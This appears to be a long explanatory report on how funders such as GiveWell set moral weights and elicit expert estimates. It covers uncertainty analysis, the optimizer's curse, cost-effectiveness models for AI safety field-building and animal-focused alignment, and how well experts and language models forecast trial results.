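GiveWell calls the values it assigns to outcomes moral weights. It based them on its staff's personal values (GiveWell, 2017). Readers of its August 2019 spreadsheet could choose a staff member by name and see how that person's weights changed the results (GiveWell, 2019). GiveWell used the median staff answer to guide its recommendations. The staff understood the models well but knew little about the lives of the people the programmes served. The weights also sometimes changed substantially when people joined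 or left the staff.

In 2019, GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. IDinsight asked them how much they would pay for a medicine that reduced the risk of death by 5 in 1,000 over ten years. The average answer for a young child was $204, which implies a value of about $41,000 per life ($204 ÷ 0.005). Respondents also chose between programmes for their community that saved different numbers of lives and gave cash to different numbers of families. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) compares the results with the old staff weights, expressing the value of each outcome in years of doubled consumption for one person.

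| Source of the weights | Death of a child under five | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff | 47 | 85 |
| Survey: willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey: choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

GiveWell then moved to a weight of 100 for both groups. To get weights for narrower age ranges, it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors in 2020. It based the new weights 60% on their answers, 30% on the years of life lost at each age and 10% on one staff member's weights. The donors' answers counted most mainly because GiveWell found the resulting pattern the most plausible, so the weights still depended heavily on its own judgment.

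GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 84 to preventing a newborn's death, 134 to preventing a five-year-old's death and 12 to preventing the death of someone over 80. It values preventing the loss of one year of healthy life to disability at 2.3. GiveWell calls this approach unsatisfactory because it grew out of ad hoc projects and lacks a clear rationale.

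Changing the weights could change which programmes get money. Suppose a life-saving programme is 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and a programme to raise incomes is 6 times as cost-effective. If GiveWell doubled its weight on consumption, the income programme would rise to 12. The life-saving programme would also rise to about 12, because healthier children tend to earn more as adults.

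GiveWell has made that change only for programmes that raise incomes. GiveWell (2025) announced a separate threshold for these programmes, under which saving a life is worth about 50 income doublings instead of 100. It planned to spend up to $10 million on them in the first year, compared with $397 million on all its grants in 2024. It still used a separate threshold in 2026.

### What can validate a value estimate?

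A funder can't check moral weights against later outcomes, but it can check whether they are consistent with each other. In Baron and colleagues' view, "inconsistency implies invalidity", although consistent answers may still be wrong. When people contradicted themselves, the researchers pointed it out and asked them to answer again without giving up their true opinions. The ratios became more consistent, and the average gap between rating-scale and person trade-off answers fell from 0.19 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, with 60 students, practice with one method improved consistency in another, while a control group didn't improve. This suggests consistency checks can help people express what they think, though the gains were modest.

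Consistency checks can also distort people's views. *Preferences and person trade-offs* criticises exercises for global burden of disease studies that made participants change answers that broke a mathematical rule. Someone who thinks every patient deserves an equal chance of treatment may reasonably say that curing 10 people of one condition is as good as curing 10 people of a worse one. Those answers don't measure how bad the conditions are, and forcing them into a ratio would hide the moral view behind them. But Baron and colleagues found the same inconsistency when they asked only how bad the conditions were, so concern for fairness can't explain all of it.

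IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that repeating the 2019 questions in Kenya in 2025 gave broadly similar results. Neither giving people more time to think nor having them explain the task back made their answers more consistent. The similar results are somewhat reassuring because answers collected six years apart probably don't just reflect a passing mood. They could still reflect a misunderstanding that the same questions produce every time.

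There is good reason to suspect that respondents misunderstand small risks. In 2019, only about 34% could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, which is worse than guessing. In earlier pilots, making a hypothetical vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay for it. The value of a life implied by their answers would therefore be about 15 times lower for the more effective vaccine.

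Results also depend on the method. The two parts of the 2019 survey gave values for a young child's life that differed by a factor of more than two. Agreement between organisations is weak evidence if they rely on each other. SoGive's *Guided moral weights clarification tools* values saving a life at £5,000 and doubling someone's consumption for a year at £50, the same 100-to-1 ratio that GiveWell starts from. SoGive, which advises donors, reached its weights through a Delphi process, but the participants may have known GiveWell's figure. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* weights three approaches equally, one of which is to adopt GiveWell's and Open Philanthropy's estimates.

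The people affected might accept a weight as fair even if nobody can prove it correct. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that funders exercise power when they set priorities, and that people in poverty should have a say in the values behind them. This is a strong argument for asking them, but it doesn't settle how much their answers should count. GiveWell points out that this depends on whether well-being means getting what you want, and on whether the respondents know more than the funder about the effects of money and illness. People's behaviour may also conflict with their answers. The survey respondents placed a high value on life, but people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, perhaps because they doubt it works.

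The people affected also disagree with each other. In the 2019 survey, 38% of respondents always chose to save a child's life, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers, while 8% always chose the cash. Asking people whether they accept the grants that result from a set of weights would test acceptance more directly than asking only for the weights.

### Averaging moral disagreement

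A funder with one budget has to use some set of weights, and averaging gives every view some influence. In Sempere's experiment, one researcher's answers about the same pair of works differed by a factor of 12, so some of the differences between researchers are probably noise too. Where they are, averaging can reduce the noise and give a better estimate of what the researchers would say after more thought.

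Averaging factual estimates works because errors above and below the true value cancel out. But if one person has carefully concluded that a life is worth 10 income doublings and another that it is worth 1,000, there may be no true value. The ordinary average of their answers is 505 and the geometric mean is 100. Neither person believes either number, and choosing which average to use is itself a moral decision.

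Refusals make it harder to choose how to combine answers. If someone says that no amount of money is worth a life, the ordinary average isn't finite unless the analyst caps that answer, and the result then depends heavily on the cap. The median avoids this problem as long as fewer than half refuse, but a refusal then counts the same as any other high number.

A funder can avoid averaging by splitting its budget, as GiveWell has begun to do. Some of the grants are then ones that people who care more about income would choose. By GiveWell's standard weights, however, an income programme that barely meets the new threshold does about half as much good per dollar as a health programme that barely meets the usual one.

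Before choosing either approach, the funder should check whether the disagreement affects the decision. With expert B's median, the invented chlorination programme costs $1,500 per death averted. Suppose a cash programme can double one person's income for a year at a cost of $20. Chlorination is then the better choice for anyone who thinks a life is worth more than 75 income doublings ($1,500 ÷ $20). If the people whose views count give values of 90, 120 and 300, they all favour chlorination, and the funder doesn't need to resolve their disagreement.

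## What elicited uncertainty does to a model's result

The comparison between chlorination and cash used one number, expert B's median. A probabilistic analysis uses the experts' whole distributions. The funder in the example will pay up to $2,000 per death averted, so the analyst can express the result for 1,000 children as a net benefit:

net benefit = $2,000 × deaths averted − $1,500

Each run of the analysis has four steps:

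1. The computer picks expert A, B or C at random, which gives the three equal weight in a linear pool.
2. It draws a reduction in deaths from that expert's curve.
3. It multiplies the reduction by 10, the number of children in 1,000 who would otherwise die.
4. It calculates the net benefit and stores the answer.

Four runs might look like this:

| Expert | Reduction in deaths | Deaths averted | Net benefit |
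|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9% | 0.9 | $300 |
| A | 4% | 0.4 | −$700 |
| C | 22% | 2.2 | $2,900 |
| A | 7% | 0.7 | −$100 |

Over many thousands of runs, the programme averts an average of 1.23 deaths and has an average net benefit of about $965. About 34% of runs show a loss. This technique is also called Monte Carlo simulation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses it in a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential risks.

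### Averaging costs or averaging benefits

The funder may also want a single cost per death averted, which is easy to miscalculate. At the experts' median reductions of 6%, 10% and 18%, the costs are $2,500, $1,500 and $833, which average $1,611. Averaging the medians first gives a reduction of 11.3%, and the cost at that reduction is $1,324.

To see why the two figures differ, suppose each expert is right about one of three districts with 1,000 children each. A funder who spends $1,500 in each district spends $4,500 and averts 0.6 + 1.0 + 1.8 = 3.4 deaths, at $1,324 per death averted. The $1,611 is the average cost if the funder instead keeps spending in each district until it has averted exactly one death there, so most of the money goes to the district where the programme works worst. A funder with a fixed budget wants to know how many deaths the budget will avert, so $1,324 is the right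 figure. The same reasoning applies if there is only one district and each expert is equally likely to be right about it.

The gap is larger when the model uses the experts' whole curves. The cost per death averted is about $1,220 at the average reduction of 12.3%, but just over $2,000 when averaged over all the runs. A funder that used the higher figure would narrowly reject a programme that is well within its limit. Runs with very small reductions cause most of the difference, because the cost per death averted rises without limit as the reduction approaches zero. If the experts thought the programme might do harm, some runs would have a negative cost per death averted, and the average would be meaningless.

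### When the spread of an input matters

Each extra percentage point of reduction adds $200 to the net benefit, whether the reduction goes from 3% to 4% or from 20% to 21%. Because the net benefit is linear in the reduction, its average depends only on the average reduction. A funder who cares only about the expected result would therefore make the same choice if all three experts were certain that the reduction was 12.3%.

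Uncertainty in an input affects the model's expected result when the model is not linear in that input. Suppose a patient's yearly rate of death is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Five-year survival is e^(−0.5), or 61%, at the lower rate and e^(−2.5), or 8%, at the higher rate, for an average of 34%. An analyst who entered the average rate of 0.3 would get 22%.

In some models, accounting for uncertainty in the inputs has little effect on the average result. Rao and two co-authors put distributions on every input in GiveWell's models of its recommended charities. Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* reports that this changed the average cost-effectiveness only very slightly.

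### Inputs that move together

Most models multiply several uncertain inputs. If the inputs are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. If they aren't, the analyst has to add the covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

average of (X × Y) = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

In the chlorination example, suppose the death rate is also uncertain. It is equally likely to be 5 or 15 per 1,000, and the reduction is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The averages are 10 per 1,000 and 10%.

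| How the two inputs are related | Average deaths averted per 1,000 children | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| A high death rate always comes with a small reduction | 0.75 | $2,000 |
| Independent | 1.00 | $1,500 |
| A high death rate always comes with a large reduction | 1.25 | $1,200 |

The bottom row might be realistic if dirty water causes most of the extra deaths in high-mortality areas, because chlorine would then prevent a larger share of them. If malaria causes the extra deaths, the top row is more realistic. The experts' separate answers about the two inputs would be the same either way, so the analyst has to ask how the inputs are related.

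### What more research would be worth

The spread of the reduction changes the value of finding out more before choosing, even though it doesn't change the funder's choice. If the three medians are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the net benefit per 1,000 children is −$300, $500 or $2,100, averaging $767, so without more information the funder should pay for the programme.

A funder who knew the true reduction would turn the programme down if the reduction was 6%. The three results would then be $0, $500 and $2,100, which average $867. Perfect information is therefore worth $100 per 1,000 children per year. For a programme that covers 500,000 children for five years, the funder should pay at most $250,000 for a trial that informs only this decision. If the result would guide programmes covering 5 million children, the limit is $2.5 million.

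The experts' full curves raise the value from $100 to about $180, because they include reductions well below 6%. Quantile averaging produces a narrower distribution, which lowers the value to roughly $75, so the choice of pooling method can determine whether a trial looks worthwhile.

Real trials are imperfect, and even a moderately informative one may be worth nothing. Suppose a trial gives a "low" result 80% of the time if the true reduction is 6% and 20% of the time if it is 10% or 18%. After a "low" result, the chance that the reduction is 6% rises from one third to two thirds. The expected net benefit is ⅔ × (−$300) + ⅓ × $1,300, or about $233, where $1,300 is the average net benefit for the two larger reductions. The funder would still go ahead, so no result of this trial could change the decision.

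Rao argues that GiveWell could use such calculations to decide which inputs are worth a new trial or more of its researchers' time. But the calculations are only as reliable as the experts' distributions.

### The optimizer's curse

A funder who ranks many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate will probably get a worse result than estimated. Every estimate contains some error, and a programme is more likely to rank first if its error is in its favour. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it arises even if the estimates are right on average before anyone ranks them.

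James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their 2007 *Correction* to it considers an analyst choosing among three options, where the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error. With 30 equally good options, the average overestimate is about two standard deviations.

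The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice, but a naive estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic. That is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. When some are much noisier than others, the funder may also choose the wrong option.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal ran two simulations of choosing among 30 programmes by their estimated effects. In the first, the true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. The top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the programme with the top estimate was the best one slightly more than half the time. In the second, 15 of the programmes were "speculative". They were no better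 or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative programme then had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Funding the programme with the highest estimate among the other 15 saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the one with the highest estimate overall.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected before evaluating that programme. This is called shrinkage:

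adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

Both spreads are standard deviations. In the simulation, w is 0.8 for an ordinary programme and 0.2 for a speculative one, so with a prior of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for an ordinary programme and 50 for a speculative one. After this adjustment, the top estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, and choosing by the adjusted estimates saved more lives than any other strategy.

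The formula works this well because titotal chose both spreads and so knew them. A real funder rarely observes a programme's true effect, so it has to guess how much true effects vary and how large its own errors are. Its errors may also be correlated, for example if several estimates rely on the same death rates. Correlation makes the curse weaker, while a few enormous errors would make it stronger.

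Before shrinking an estimate, the analyst also needs to know whether the expert has already done so. If expert C reached 18% after considering how similar programmes had performed, C has already shrunk the estimate, and shrinking it again would count the same doubts twice. If C reported only the result of a promising trial, the estimate still needs adjusting.

### GiveWell's reply and the case for a formula

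Noah Haber, one of the winners of GiveWell's 2022 contest for critiques of its work, argued that GiveWell's estimates were subject to the optimizer's curse. He proposed assigning distributions to the inputs, running simulations and judging each programme by a low point in its results, such as the 20th percentile. For the invented chlorination programme, the 20th percentile is a reduction of about 5.4%, or roughly $2,800 per death averted. The funder would reject the programme on that basis, although its expected cost is about $1,220 per death averted.

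GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) replies that it already adjusts doubtful inputs. A trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large given the small effects on schooling. It barely adjusts the estimate for seasonal malaria drugs, because several good trials found similar results. Also judging programmes by the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness would penalise deworming twice for the same uncertainty.

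GiveWell accepts that it could instead apply one adjustment to the final result, if it first removed its other adjustments. It prefers to adjust the inputs because its staff find it easier to say what effect on income is plausible than what cost-effectiveness is. It also wants reviewers to see its best guess for each input.

It found two places where it hadn't been sceptical enough. It had averaged very noisy laboratory tests in each country to estimate how far insecticide resistance weakens bed nets, so it reduced the nets' effect by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It had also estimated rotavirus's share of young children's diarrhoea deaths by dividing one set of estimated deaths by another. This gave 2% in Bihar, India, and 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria, although a trial in India had found that a rotavirus vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%.

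GiveWell also planned to publish more sensitivity checks, which show how the result changes when an input does. Its example is a bed net campaign in Uganda, with a best guess of 18 times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers and quartiles of 7 and 27 times. The malaria death rate in young children had one of the widest ranges of the inputs, with a best guess of 0.6% and quartiles of 0.3% and 0.9%. Moving it to either quartile would change the estimated number of child deaths averted by half.

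Sensitivity checks and simulations cannot reveal a benefit or harm that the model leaves out, so GiveWell also considers evidence from outside the model, such as the charity's track record and trusted experts' views of the programme.

The critic titotal accepts that the deworming adjustment deals with one cause of the curse, but suspects that GiveWell judges each programme in isolation without allowing for its own selection of the best-looking ones. No further correction is needed if GiveWell's inputs are its considered beliefs, with all its doubts included, but the most uncertain programmes will still rank too high if its adjustments for them are too small. GiveWell says it can't prove that its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it rarely learns the true values.

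In a post, Rao applied formal shrinkage to GiveWell's top charities. New Incentives, which pays parents to have their children vaccinated, fell from second place to fourth. The result depends on the prior, which Rao chose partly for convenience, and on how much of the uncertainty is included. With an eighth of the estimated spread, the ranking didn't change, and with a quarter, New Incentives fell only to third. Rao no longer endorses some of the arguments in the post.

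Rao's warning against putting distributions on only some of the inputs is useful whichever approach a funder takes. Suppose one charity relies on precise trials from a very different setting, and another on less precise trials from the place where it works. If the analyst includes only the trials' confidence intervals, the second charity's estimate will look more uncertain, although the first's may actually be more uncertain. Analysts can fill this gap by asking experts how uncertain they are about applying the trial results elsewhere.

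In the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, someone from Coefficient Giving writes that the curse is probably an issue there as well as at GiveWell, and that it is one reason to divide money among different worldviews. Another commenter quotes GiveWell's 2011 view that analysts can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula, and that most who try adjust far too little.

### The Center for AI Safety's field-building models

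Funders of AI safety work have much less outcome data than GiveWell. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models of programmes meant to bring more people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool).

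The model multiplies a chain of inputs for each year of a participant's career, adds up the years and subtracts what the participant would have done without the programme. In its simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years and would otherwise do nothing relevant. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars.

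The table shows how the estimates for four real or typical programmes change as the model includes more inputs. Atlas was a fellowship for high school students, and MLSS was the center's summer course for undergraduates.

| Inputs included so far (research years per $1 million) | Atlas | MLSS | University student group | Undergraduate research stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
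| Chance of a research career, and type of job | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of the research | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving the field and discounting | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* defines the models' inputs and lists their values. The inputs came from surveys of practitioners and from the center's staff. Most were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", then adjusted to fit together. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss their programme's inputs, so the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were very unsure. Despite this documentation, one reader asked which of the important inputs were based on evidence from the programmes and which on the staff's own views.

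The discount rate is one of two inputs with an especially large effect. The model values research 20% less for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now counts for about 11% as much as work done today. This makes all the estimates much smaller but mostly doesn't change their ranking, because the four programmes produce research at roughly similar times. The student group's research comes somewhat sooner, since some of its members are already PhD students, so the group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

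The other is the relevance of different research topics. According to the post, two plausible views could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000. The highest answers would dominate a panel's mean. If three experts said that a topic was 1, 30 and 1,000 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, the median would be 30 but the mean would be 344.

Structured elicitation would have helped most with the factual inputs. An analyst could have asked people who run different programmes, "Of 100 students who receive a stipend, how many will work in AI safety research five years later? How many would have done so without it?" Their 90% intervals would have shown whether the gap between stipends and the student group was larger than the uncertainty. Including outsiders on the panel would also have reduced the risk of bias, since the center was evaluating its own course. Records of what accepted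 and narrowly rejected applicants went on to do would be better still. A panel could also have shown how far experts disagree about relevance, though a more careful procedure would not have resolved the disagreement.

### A model of aligning AI with animal welfare

Dickens's *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026) compares work on making advanced AI pursue any intended goal with work on making it care about animals. The second kind of work matters only if the general problem gets solved and the resulting AI would not be good for animals anyway. Dickens set all the inputs himself:

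| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is to solve | 3 to 30 | Intuition |
| How far early work on it attracts more work | 1 to 10 times | Intuition |
| Chance that the general problem gets solved | 12% | A separate model of costs and spending |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% | Reasoning about two scenarios |

The first two rows are 90% intervals. In the model, a dollar makes on average 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on the general one (90% interval 0.22 to 5.1), after allowing for the chance that the progress will not matter. If both intuitive ranges are lognormal, their means are about 12.1 and 4.0, and 12.1 × 4.0 × 0.12 × 0.30 gives roughly the same result. But the median is only about 1.1, so the two kinds of work are almost equally likely to achieve more per dollar.

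Averaging the inverse ratio would make general alignment look about 1.5 times as cost-effective as the animal work. The published ratio of 1.7 correctly compares expected benefits only if the advantages of the animal work don't depend on how hard the general problem is. The model assumes they don't, and no evidence supports or contradicts this.

The result is also sensitive to the ranges set by intuition. Counting only animal welfare, the model favours the animal work by 2.7 to 1, but if early work attracts no further work, general alignment becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective as the animal work. The input Dickens considers most uncertain is how bad a future with aligned AI would be for animals if it went badly, relative to how good it would be if it went well. He used 0.01 to 0.1 but writes that 100 or more would be reasonable, a value that would strongly favour the animal work.

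Dickens also points out that his belief that current alignment methods are unlikely to succeed influenced two inputs that the model treats as independent. The result matched his prior intuition, and he acknowledges that he may have unintentionally steered the inputs towards it. Recording several people's answers before anyone ran the model would have guarded against this bias.

An elicitation could start with how much further work early research attracts, since that input can reverse the model's result and can be partly checked. The question might be: "If a funder spends $1 million on this research next year, how much more will others spend on it over the following five years than they would have otherwise?" People who had watched other small research fields grow could answer from experience. Nobody has comparable experience of how advanced AI will treat animals, so a panel could provide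 a wider range of views on that input, but there would be no track record to judge them by.

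## How well experts predict trial results and long-term survival

Experts' estimates of survival and programme effects are easier to check than a panel's views on how advanced AI will treat animals, which may never be checkable. If doctors keep following their patients, or a funder pays for a large enough trial, an analyst can compare the estimates with what happened.

### Elicited survival and later follow-up

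The published evidence on survival is mostly about how analysts ask experts for estimates, not how accurate those estimates are. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* covers the six published studies, mostly based on SHELF, and the four company submissions to NICE described earlier, two of which used the York protocol. It reports no comparison of the experts' estimates with survival at later follow-up. The earliest of the six studies, on a cell therapy for children and young adults with leukaemia, dates from 2019, so several more years of data could now exist to test its estimates.

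Health economists use experts for external validation, but this checks the model against the experts' estimates without testing the estimates themselves. In three of the six studies, the analysts discarded any survival curve that fell outside the range the experts thought plausible. Suppose three curves put ten-year survival at 15%, 30% and 45%, and the experts' range is 20% to 40%. The analyst would keep only the 30% curve. If 45% of patients are alive after ten years, the analyst will have discarded the right curve because of the experts' range, and the mistake will not be visible in the model's results.

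The other three studies used the experts' distributions to fit the curves. In one of them, Willigers and colleagues asked experts for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of ten-year survival in a kidney disease. They then asked what survival would be at 20 years if 40% of patients were alive at ten years, and if 70% were. Researchers can test such answers in stages as they follow patients up. In the other five studies, each expert gave upper and lower limits and a central value. Limits without a stated probability are hard to score because it is unclear how often the true value should fall outside them.

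The review also describes practices that could make the estimates too optimistic or too alike. One study drew its experts from the investigators who had run the trial. Willigers and colleagues showed their experts some possible survival curves beforehand and acknowledged that this could have biased the answers. None of the six published studies included the experts' declarations of interest.

A fair test of experts' survival estimates would need many treatments. Suppose an expert's 90% interval for five-year survival is 35% to 60%, and 62 of 100 patients in the trial are alive at five years. The result is outside the interval, but with so few patients the true survival rate could easily be anywhere from 52% to 71%. Estimates for the same treatment at five, ten and twenty years aren't independent tests, because a treatment that does better than expected at five years will probably also do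 so at ten. Some patients may live longer because of a later drug that the experts had no reason to foresee.

### Forecasts of experiments

Social scientists have tested their predictions more thoroughly, because their experiments finish sooner. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope used an online experiment in which nearly 10,000 people did a tedious task under one of 18 treatments, such as different kinds of incentive. Each treatment had about 550 participants, enough to make the results precise enough to judge forecasts against. They asked 314 academics to predict the results of 15 of the treatments.

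Across those treatments, the academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It was also more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

Averaging experts' forecasts also helps with choosing between policies. In Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, 863 academics made 9,295 forecasts of the effects of programmes, including psychotherapy and soft-skills training, in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. An individual expert picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time. The average of 30 randomly drawn experts picked it 86% of the time.

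The gain has a limit, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from one expert to the next. If each expert's error has an independent part with a standard deviation of 10 points and a shared part with a standard deviation of 5, the typical error of an average of n experts is

√(5² + 10² ÷ n)

The error is 11.2 points with one expert, 5.3 with 30 and 5.0 with 300. After the first few dozen experts, nearly all the remaining error is common to all of them, so adding more experts barely reduces it.

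### Shared optimism

Experts tend to overestimate how well interventions work. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of their results before releasing them. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, although the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

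*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) found that, across five studies, 640 behavioural scientists predicted behaviour no better than simple rules such as assuming that a treatment has no effect. The scientists overestimated the effects of interventions and how often other researchers would replicate published psychology findings.

Bowen's result is compatible with the high correlation in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment. Suppose three programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and an expert predicts 10, 20 and 30. The correlation is perfect, but the average error is 18 points. Someone who predicted no effect each time would be wrong by only 2 points on average. The expert could tell a funder which programme to choose, but not whether any was worth the money. A cost-effectiveness model needs the size of the effect, so Bowen's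 result is more worrying for this purpose.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts to correct for the optimism. In the invented chlorination example, the linear pool has a mean reduction of 12.3%, and the funder needs at least 7.5%. If experts like A, B and C typically predicted effects 1.5 times their real size, the analyst would lower the mean to 8.2%, or about $1,830 per death averted, and the programme would still qualify. If they typically predicted twice the real effect, the mean would fall to about 6.2% and the programme would cost too much. The analyst can learn how much such experts overpredict only from past forecasts of similar effects.

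How an analyst asks the question can add to the exaggeration. Imas, Jung and colleagues found that people who consider several alternatives side by side, such as a set of possible wages, predict much larger differences in behaviour than people who consider only one. The second group's predictions were closer to how people actually responded. An analyst who wants estimates for chlorine dispensers, vouchers and automatic chlorinators might therefore ask different experts about each.

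### Who forecasts best

Academic standing has been a weak predictor of accuracy. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, professors had an average error of 169 points on the task's scale, compared with 171 for PhD students, 187 for undergraduates and 198 for MBA students. The academics were no better than the others at ranking the treatments.

| Characteristic of the forecaster | DellaVigna and Pope | DellaVigna and Vivalt |
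|---|---|---|
| Being an academic | Smaller errors, but no better ranking of treatments | Slightly more accurate |
| Expertise in the field | No link with accuracy | No link with accuracy |
| Confidence | Some link with accuracy | More confident people were less accurate |
| Accuracy on other questions | Some link with accuracy | Clear link from one study to the next |

The last row supports the idea behind performance weighting, that some people consistently forecast better than others. The platform has an advantage over most elicitation panels because it can track the same people across many studies. On this evidence, choosing the most confident expert would be a mistake. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters was also more accurate, but other repeat forecasters were not, so experience alone doesn't explain the panel's accuracy.

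Specialist knowledge may matter more for predicting results in medicine than in social experiments. An economist from another field may learn most of what a specialist knows from a good description of a social experiment, but a cancer specialist who has treated hundreds of patients with a rare tumour may know things that no summary contains.

### Language models as forecasters of trial results

Language models can now forecast many of the same kinds of effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies and asked for a mean and a range for each effect. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released after the knowledge cutoffs of the models that forecast their results. The models had no internet access.

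Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, about half the 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Bowen's behavioural scientists failed to beat that kind of rule, but the two tests used different studies, and Vivalt did not have human experts answer the same questions as the model.

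The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly good. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of the reported effects fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, and wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. For the oldest model, GPT-5.1, only 65% of the effects fell inside the ranges.

Part of any forecaster's measured error comes from chance in the trial. Where Vivalt could estimate this part, removing it lowered GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015. A forecast of what a trial will report should therefore have a wider range than a forecast of the true effect. The input to a cost-effectiveness model should be the true effect, so an analyst who enters a range for the trial result will overstate the uncertainty.

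Some results might have been in the models' training data despite the cutoffs. Vivalt checked this by removing the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half the sample, and the models still beat the average of the other papers. A bigger limitation is that the sample includes only well-documented plans whose results Vivalt could match to a question, and these may be easier to forecast than most.

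These error rates are also of little use for judging predictions about child mortality. If 1% of children die each year and chlorine prevents a tenth of those deaths, the effect is only 0.01 standard deviations, so an error of 0.053 would be about five times the effect. A model or a person could therefore look extremely accurate on Vivalt's scale but still not be accurate enough for a funder who needs to know whether chlorination prevents 5% of deaths or 25%.

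### The panel on water chlorination

The published estimates for chlorination do differ by about that much. A 2022 meta-analysis by Kremer and colleagues pooled trials of several ways to improve water quality and found that these methods reduced deaths among under-fives by 28% to 30%. According to GiveWell, the result depends heavily on how the analyst selects and weights trials, and on how they treat trials that combined chlorine with something else, such as handwashing lessons.

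GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago* (2023) gives the 12% mentioned earlier as GiveWell's own estimate from five trials of chlorination alone. GiveWell's 2025 description of the panel puts that estimate at 14%. After adjustments, including one for local death rates from diarrhoea, GiveWell's estimates range from 6% to 11%.

The table applies each estimate to the invented programme, which costs $1.50 per child where 1% of children die each year.

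| Estimate | Reduction in deaths | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer and colleagues | 28% to 30% | $500 to $536 |
| GiveWell, five trials | 14% | $1,071 |
| GiveWell, after adjustments | 6% to 11% | $1,364 to $2,500 |

With a limit of $2,000, only the bottom of GiveWell's adjusted range would change the decision. Where death rates are lower or costs are higher, the choice between 14% and 8% could determine the decision.

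The Forecasting Research Institute planned to put the question to about 95 people.

| Group | Approximate number | Planned time for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in water quality | 10 | 5 to 10 hours |
| Cost-effectiveness modellers from similar organisations | 15 | Up to 20 hours |
| PhD students in economics or public health | 10 | 25 hours |
| Superforecasters | 10 | 20 hours |
| Screened members of the public | 50 | 5 hours |

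GiveWell most wanted to hear from the specialists, but they would be about a tenth of the participants and supply less than a tenth of the hours. If the analyst weighted every participant equally, members of the public would have more than half of the total weight. Reporting each group separately would avoid this and show whether specialists' forecasts differ from those of people who are good at forecasting in general.

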